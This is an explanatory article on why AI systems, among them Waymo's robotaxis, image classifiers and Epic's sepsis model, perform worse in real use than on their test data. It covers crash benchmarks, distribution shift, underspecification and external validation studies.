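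Waymo also adjusts for location by weighting each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are close (0.67 and 0.56), but they are 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix.

The last adjustment is for crashes that people never report. Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, 32% of them are missing from police records. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag crashes. If police records miss some of those, the comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are.

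### Three serious crashes

Waymo's headline figures are the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, and the two counts behind them follow from those. If human drivers would have had $E$ serious crashes and Waymo had $O$, then

$$E - O = 55, \qquad \frac{O}{E} \approx 0.052,$$

which gives $E \approx 58$ and $O \approx 3$. The same arithmetic works for the other outcomes:

| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
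|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals use the same reasoning as the Clopper-Pearson interval, but with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For three crashes, the plausible range for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8. That is 1% to 15% of the benchmark's 58 crashes, a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The calculation treats the benchmark as exact, so it doesn't allow for mistakes in how Waymo built the benchmark or for random error, which is small because the benchmark is based on billions of miles of human driving.

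The claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than the average driver is well supported, but the evidence for individual cities is much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in Atlanta, where its cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two on average over that distance, and none about 15% of the time.

The percentage has also risen as the miles have grown. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes at about 170 million miles and 94% fewer at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). At a benchmark of about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, both figures imply a total of about three, so the improvement probably reflects more driving without another serious crash. The count could still be missing some, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. One extra crash would lower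 the reduction from 95% to 93%.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference from human drivers. At the American average that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Even if none of Waymo's three serious crashes killed anyone, the upper confidence bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above that average. The average is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo points instead to simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, so its evidence depends on the simulator's accuracy. In the simulation, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

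### Outside checks and the critics

Peer reviewers have examined the method and an earlier set of results. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a comparison over 56.7 million miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises the results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. At Waymo's current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 12 serious crashes over that distance, so 85% fewer means roughly two. The estimate was much less certain than it is now.

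Waymo's researchers wrote the study, and reviewers don't usually count the crashes again. Others can check the count, because the crash reports are public and Waymo releases the rest of its data, but the mileage comes from the company. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

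Insurance claims are a more useful check because they don't depend on police reports and they reflect who was liable, which Waymo's crash counts don't. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25 million miles, which found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Swiss Re's involvement makes the results more credible, but the study wasn't independent of Waymo.

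A robotaxi could beat the average human driver while still driving worse than a careful person, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Waymo compares its software with an alert, sober driver in simulation, but says that nobody has the mileage data to make the same comparison using real crash rates. Waymo also can't adjust its crash-rate comparisons for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

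Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are also concerned that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. This limits where the result applies, but an ODD is meant to restrict where a car drives. The comparison covers Waymo's cars on surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow.

The figures also combine every software version Waymo has used. Waymo defends this by saying that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and it relies on a separate safety process to approve new releases. If the count of miles must restart after each update, as Littlewood argues, the 271 million miles are evidence more about how Waymo develops software than about the version on the road today.

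Crash counts leave out problems that don't end in a crash. According to an article on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026), apparently copied from The Verge, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and such delays rarely appear in the federal reports.

### Failures inside the declared conditions

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company General Motors owned. The taxi also hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision and pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

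A city street in the evening was well inside the ODD, but Cruise's testing had not prepared the software for a person under the car. Road testing would probably not have found the problem. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its driverless cars had covered only about five million. Cruise later admitted sending federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, which is a reason for caution about any safety record that starts with a company's own reports.

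American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had long had a feature to keep them from holding up buses. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After this change, cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

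School buses are ordinary traffic, so this was inside the ODD. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025) gives the fleet's mileage as about two million miles a week, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. By the rule of three, the new release would have needed about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one citation. The fleet drove that far in under two weeks, but only after the release, and the 100 million miles driven by earlier versions couldn't reveal a fault that the update introduced.

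Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. Austin's school district then reported five more incidents from that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December, but the district had counted 24 incidents in total by mid-January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). In one January case, the fallback seems to have failed. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), an aggregator's summary, attributes the case to a remote worker who wrongly confirmed that no children were present.

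In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

**The San Francisco power cut.** In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the road. HeadTopics reports that at least 63 needed people to retrieve them and that one emergency vehicle waited 40 minutes. Waymo hadn't excluded unlit traffic lights from its operational design domain (ODD). Its software treats a junction with unlit lights as a four-way stop, and the company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived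 at once that a queue built up. A test with one car at a dark junction wouldn't have shown this, because the failure came from hundreds of cars needing confirmation at the same time.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep and slowed the car, but still drove in. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty car had needed rescue from high water in the city on 4 April.

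The cars recognized the flooding but had no rule to stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers software going back to March 2022, so four years of testing and updates had not fixed the gap. Waymo first narrowed what it calls its "approved scope of operation", using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. Those conditions had therefore been inside the ODD until then. The new limits weren't enough, since Waymo paused service in Texas and Georgia in May after cars entered flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

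**People in the road.** In January 2026 a child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo also says that an attentive human would have hit her harder. Waymo's cars regularly encounter people in the road, and its developers plan for this hazard. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been driving more cautiously so close to a school.

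In May, a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors, and when they had passed, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports Waymo's explanation that the software didn't retain the officer's command once he was out of view. Police directing traffic are part of city driving, so the junction was inside the ODD. The software would have passed a test that showed it only a single clear view of an officer's signal, because the error depended on the officer being hidden afterwards.

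**Closed freeway lanes.** Waymo began offering freeway trips in 2025. In April 2026 six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to deal with closures, but on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the entries to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding another hazard. A car that doesn't recognise a closure can't obey a rule about it, whether or not Waymo counted roadworks as inside the ODD. The 13 entries happened on only three dates. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so the entries are closer to three independent failures than to 13.

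When Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June, it knew about the hazard and had updated its software to fix it. Its cars still entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong. Waymo restricted operations again on 6 November, but three more cars entered a construction zone on 9 November. Two days later, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo also stopped freeway service in other states, then recalled all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

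These 24 entries don't affect the 95% figure, because none of them caused a collision and Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways. California will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work.

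## Why does a system do worse in use than on its test set?

Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses after a software update. A system can also get worse without any change to its software, because the cases it meets no longer resemble those in its test set.

### Inputs, answers and rules can each change

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ the right answer to it. The distribution behind a test set assigns a probability to each pair, which factors in two ways:

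$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) sorts shifts by the factor that changes:

- In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same. A bank buys new scanners that produce darker images, and a cheque for 150 dollars is still a cheque for 150 dollars.
- In a *label shift*, some answers become more common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. After years of inflation, customers write more four-figure amounts in the same handwriting.
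- In a *concept shift*, the inputs stay the same but the right answer to some of them changes. A customer writes 150 in figures and "one hundred and fifteen" in words. If the bank decides that words now override figures, the right answer for that image goes from 150 to 115.

Label shift can do a lot of harm even when the system handles each kind of case as well as ever. Take a disease detector that raises an alarm for 90% of ill patients (its *sensitivity*) and stays silent for 95% of healthy ones (its *specificity*). If a share $\pi$ of patients is ill, the share of alarms that are right is

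$$\frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

A detector that catches 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones can be much less reliable in one setting than in another. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients are ill, 1,000 patients produce 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so 67% of alarms are right. In a screening programme where 1% are ill, 1,000 people produce 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 15% are right. The detector's overall accuracy rises slightly, from 94.5% to 95.0%, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would miss the fall in the share of correct alarms.

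### Cues that stop working

A covariate shift is harmful only if the system performs worse on the new inputs than on the old ones. It often does, because it has learned to rely on something that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data.

Suppose one landlord's tenants all pay their 1,200-dollar rent with pale green cheques. A network trained to read cheque amounts from the bank's post can learn that a green cheque is more likely to be for 1,200 dollars, which helps when the handwriting is smudged. The held-out test set includes later cheques from the same tenants, so the cue raises the test score too. When the rent goes up, the cue starts to cause misreadings. Researchers call this kind of link between colour and amount a *spurious correlation*.

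*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that Winkler and colleagues reported on in 2019. The network relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a network has to use the ink to get the highest possible test score. In practice, it would be used on lesions that no doctor had marked yet.

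*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) measured the effect with buses and trucks. It varied how strongly colour correlated with vehicle type, then tested each system on data with the same bias and on unbiased data. Raising the bias from 0.75 to 0.9 increased the score for trucks by 4.2% on the biased test and reduced it by 21% on the unbiased one. A developer who saw only the biased test results would have concluded that the system was improving.

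Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that simple classifiers pick up spurious cues even on easy tasks that they could solve without them. They traced this to geometric and statistical imbalances that the cues create in the training data.

### Equal test scores, different systems

Using surgical ink as a cue improves the test score, so every well-trained network should learn to do it. D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to a different problem. A training process is *underspecified* if it can produce many systems that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Which one the developer gets may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

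Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies used the same code and data and differed only in the random numbers used in training. On the ordinary test pictures, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ordinary scores were almost no help in predicting which copies would do better on the pixelated pictures.

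More training data raised the scores but did not remove the problem. A larger classifier, first trained on another huge picture collection, scored 86.2% on the ordinary test and 46.2% on pictures with very low contrast. The scores of its 30 copies had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on the ordinary test and 1.9 on the low-contrast one.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a narrow medical network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the small number of new images (287) could not easily explain the difference. Two copies whose confidence was almost equally well calibrated on four familiar cameras differed clearly in calibration on the new one. This supports the decision by the makers of IDx-DR, another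 system for detecting diabetic eye disease, to allow only one model of camera.

Underspecification also gives the bank a reason to retest its cheque reader after retraining it, even with the same cheques and code. The new copy may match the old one on the standard test but handle faded ink differently. D'Amour and colleagues recommend a separate *stress test* for each behaviour that users need and the standard test doesn't check.

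### The rebuilt ImageNet

A system may also do worse in use because its developers tuned it to the test set, for example by trying fifty rejection thresholds and keeping the one that scored best. By 2019, researchers had been competing on the same ImageNet pictures for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to check how much this tuning mattered.

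Recht and colleagues followed the procedure used to build the original ImageNet test set as closely as they could. They collected new pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for ImageNet, choosing ones uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Paid workers saw grids of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed a given object. The share of workers who select a picture is its *selection frequency*, and the researchers chose 10,000 pictures whose frequencies matched those in the original set. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories.

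If $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, $D$ and $D'$ the distributions they come from, and $L$ the error rate, the difference in error has three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{tuning to the old test}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution shift}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}.$$

Every system was less accurate on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet system fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain this drop, because chance moves a score on 10,000 pictures by only about one point.

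Tuning to the test set doesn't explain it well either. Newer systems had gone through more rounds of tuning, so their old scores should have been the most inflated. In fact, the ranking hardly changed, and the newer systems lost slightly less. On ImageNet the relationship was roughly

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2 \text{ points}.$$

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that tuning had lowered every system's score on the new test by the same amount.

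The remaining explanation is distribution shift, which they had tried to avoid. To see how much the scores depended on the choice of pictures, they made two more test sets from the same pool, using pictures that more workers had selected. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set for one and 2.1 points higher for the other. All the pictures had correct labels, but average accuracy varied by 14 points across the three new sets, depending on which pictures were chosen.

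Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the frequencies were rough. Most Flickr search results are poor examples of the object, so a result with a high frequency was often a poor example that had scored well by chance. The same frequency on an original ImageNet picture was more likely to be accurate. When 40 workers judged each picture again, the average frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the supposedly matched replacements. After correcting for this, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

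The new pictures were mostly harder, and the old scores were more trustworthy than they had seemed. But careful researchers copied a documented procedure and still ended up with a noticeably different distribution, so it can be hard to get a representative sample.

### When the setting really changes

Recht and colleagues tried to keep the distribution fixed. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the distribution changes as it might in real use, for instance because a system trained at some sites has to work at others. The table below shows five of its comparisons. Scores run from 0 to 100, but each task has its own measure, so they can be compared only within a row.

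| Task | What changes | Score without the shift | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal in a wildlife photo | Camera location | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Spot tumour tissue in a slide | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Find heads of wheat in a photo | Growing region and season | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classify land use from a satellite image (worst region) | Year | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Complete a line of code | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |

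A lower score in a new place doesn't prove that the difference from the training data caused it, because the task may be harder there. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. For the wheat and satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a comparison system partly on data from the new setting and scored both systems there. On wheat, the comparison system scored 13.7 points higher, which is how much the original system lost by not training on the new fields.

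These tasks are all narrow and have clear answers, yet performance on them still drops a lot. These results can't be used to estimate how often narrow systems suffer such drops, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets that had them. They left out others where the shift made no appreciable difference, including recognising objects in street scenes from different places and judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews by new users. They also tried three training methods designed to resist shifts. None closed the gap, and on most of the datasets these methods did no better than ordinary training.

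### Accuracy on the line

The regular pattern in the rebuilt ImageNet turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from decades-old methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's score on a test set from its training distribution against its score on one from a shifted distribution.

On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a line. The fit is best after a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function:

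$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{test accuracy}) + v.$$

The line's $R^2$, the share of the variation it explains, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, and 0.984 for the satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple explanation, in which every picture has a difficulty, every model has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. If the new pictures are harder on average, every model's accuracy falls in the same predictable way. With $u = 1$ and $v = -0.35$, a model that scored 95% on the test set would score about 90% after the shift, and one that scored 99% would score about 97.6%.

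Some shifts don't follow the line. On the tumour slides, models that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% at the new one. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, $R^2$ was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures. Models first trained on other data sometimes followed a separate line, as with the wildlife photos. The pattern also depends on the shift being independent of the particular model, so it can fail when an attacker chooses the inputs.

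### Can testers know the drop in advance?

Miller and colleagues' results suggest that developers can forecast a drop, and D'Amour and colleagues' suggest that they can't. The results are compatible because they concern different comparisons. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested had original scores from 21% to 83%, and a line fitted across such a wide range shows which of two very different models will do better. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 would all sit at nearly the same point along the line. They differ in their distance above or below it, which is also what matters to a bank choosing between two good cheque readers.

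Forecasting from the line also requires labelled data from the new setting, because someone has to score a group of models there to find $u$ and $v$ before a developer can predict the result for another model. For example, nobody could have drawn the line for the rebuilt ImageNet before Recht and colleagues rebuilt it. The line therefore saves work in a setting that someone has already sampled, but helps little elsewhere.

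Later work has also made the line look less general. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports real datasets on which the models with better test scores did worse after the shift. On such datasets, a developer who picks the model with the best test score will pass over the one that would do best in use. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many benchmarks produce a line because their shifts leave the harmful spurious cues in place, as if green cheques were still for 1,200 dollars, so models that rely on those cues still score well.

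A good average can also hide a group of inputs for which the line does not hold. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a search method called OODSelect to look for such groups. They trained thousands of models in one setting and looked for examples from a second setting that the best models got wrong, separating out examples that were merely difficult (MIT IMES, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). A search like this is bound to find some such examples by chance, but the result is more persuasive because the groups had a recognisable theme.

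The evidence is still mixed in 2026. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) covers data pooled from sources with different mixes of answers, where a model can use signs of the source as a cue to the answer. Across five training runs, a model's score on its worst group before the shift predicted its score afterwards poorly. The size of the shift predicted it well, but a developer would have to know that size in advance.

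Some older tests are less informative for models trained on very large collections of web pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that researchers designed those tests to differ from ImageNet, but a model trained on much of the web has probably seen plenty of fog and blur. Such models still lose accuracy. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that an effect like frosted glass lowered the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a general vision model from 2021, by 9.4%. Frost lowered the accuracy of a food classifier built on DINOv2, a model from 2023, by 3.3%.

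### Estimating the drop without labels

When a bank starts to receive cheques from a new region, it has the images on the first day but learns the correct amounts only after clerks have read them. Whether the bank can estimate the new failure rate from the images alone depends on which factor has changed.

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the bank can reweight its old test results to match the new mix, as in importance sampling. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this assumes the right answer to each input hasn't changed. Reweighting works if a bank goes from mostly business cheques to mostly personal ones, but not if it buys new scanners, because the old test set has no images from them.

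If only the frequency of each answer has changed, the system's own outputs reveal the new frequencies. The disease detector raises alarms for a share $a = 0.90\pi + 0.05(1-\pi)$ of patients, so

$$\pi = \frac{a - 0.05}{0.85}.$$

If a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and raises alarms for 5.85% of people screened, we can infer without a single diagnosis that 1% of them are ill and that 15% of alarms are right. But if specificity has also slipped to 94%, the alarm rate is 6.84%, and the same calculation, still assuming 95%, gives 2.2% ill and 28% of alarms right, when the true figures are 1% and 13%. Several things usually change at once in practice, and *Counterfactual Model Testing* notes that most research on such estimates makes strong assumptions about where the change comes from.

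Correcting for the new frequencies can make a system answer fewer requests. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a system that answers a request only when it is confident enough, using a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. When 30% of requests were outside the assistant's scope, only 75% of the system's answers were right. Adjusting for the exact new proportions brought this back to 94%, but the system then answered only 46% of requests.

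A concept shift changes the correct answers without changing the inputs, so analysing the inputs can't detect it. When the bank decides that words override figures, for example, the images look the same as before. *Available Guardrails* simulated a mild concept shift, and its monitoring detected the shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Other methods estimate accuracy on new data from the system's confidence. Suppose a cheque reader is right on 99% of test cheques. The bank finds the confidence level that 99% of those cheques exceed, then counts how many new cheques exceed it. If 97% do, the estimated accuracy is 97%. *ALSA* (2025) compares several methods on two rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10. This threshold method was off by 1.3 points on one version and 4.6 on the other, while averaging the system's confidence was off by 4.8 and 8.0. The best method on the second version was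 off by 0.6 there but by 5.1 on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, where three of the other six methods did better.

These methods work only if confidence relates to accuracy after the shift as it did before. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that it often doesn't, and that a score based on agreement between predictions can rise while the predictions are consistently wrong. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that newer vision models' confidence matched their accuracy better on the rebuilt ImageNet than on the original. This is most likely because the models were underconfident on the original, so a fall in accuracy brought it closer to their confidence. A larger fall could leave them overconfident. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for predicting performance fail where spurious correlations are strong, which is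 where a warning would be most useful.

*Operadic consistency* (2026) predicts a language model's accuracy from the consistency of its own answers to questions that need several steps of reasoning. The relationship between consistency and accuracy in eleven models predicted the accuracy of a twelfth with an average error of 3.0 points and a largest error of 13.1. Those eleven had already been scored on the same test, so the method makes it easier to test a new model, but not to test models in a new setting. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) claims to need no data from the new setting. It used the internal structure of 48 models to predict which would cope best with a shift, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A ranking can help the bank choose a cheque reader, but it doesn't give the failure rate.

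Even the good estimates are too imprecise for a system that rarely fails. The banks in 1998 wanted an error rate below 1%, and a method that is typically off by one percentage point can't distinguish a cheque reader that meets this limit from one that fails twice as often. It is even less useful for a target of one error in 10,000. The alternative is to label some of the new inputs. By the rule of three, 300 new cheques without a misreading give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, and a clerk could check them in 50 minutes. For the screening programme, though, the right answers may take months to arrive.

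## How did narrow medical and weather systems fare outside their test data?

Researchers have tested several narrow medical tools on labelled cases from the hospitals and clinics that use them. Some tools scored far below their developers' figures, and others matched those figures. AI weather models forecast well on average but can fail on storms stronger than any in their training data.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

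Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Researchers usually grade such models by *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

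Epic developed its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 stays in the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 of those stays, and 12% of its alarms were right. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics.

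In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and left out scores that came after a doctor had acted. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its reported accuracy may have come partly from doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition.

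The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

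### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86.

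| Health system | Encounters | AUC | Sepsis rate | Alarm threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

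This time the developer's figure was accurate. The old model ran on the same patients without showing alerts and did worse than the new one at every site, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital can't copy another's alert threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Although MetroHealth has the highest AUC, Oregon's alarms are correct more often because sepsis is more common there.

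On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

The definition of sepsis also counts patients whose sepsis nobody noticed as not having it, because it requires a doctor to have ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. The study therefore can't show whether the model finds the cases that doctors miss, where an alarm would be most valuable.

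A model can score high in use but still well below its score in the developer's own tests. For the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, a sepsis model, *Transforming sepsis management* lists an AUC of 0.97 in internal testing and 0.88 in a study of about 590,000 patients at five hospitals.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays to train and test a neural network. The training X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana.

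Pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and about 1% of NIH's. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. The AUC was this high because roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, while four in five of the patients without pneumonia came from NIH.

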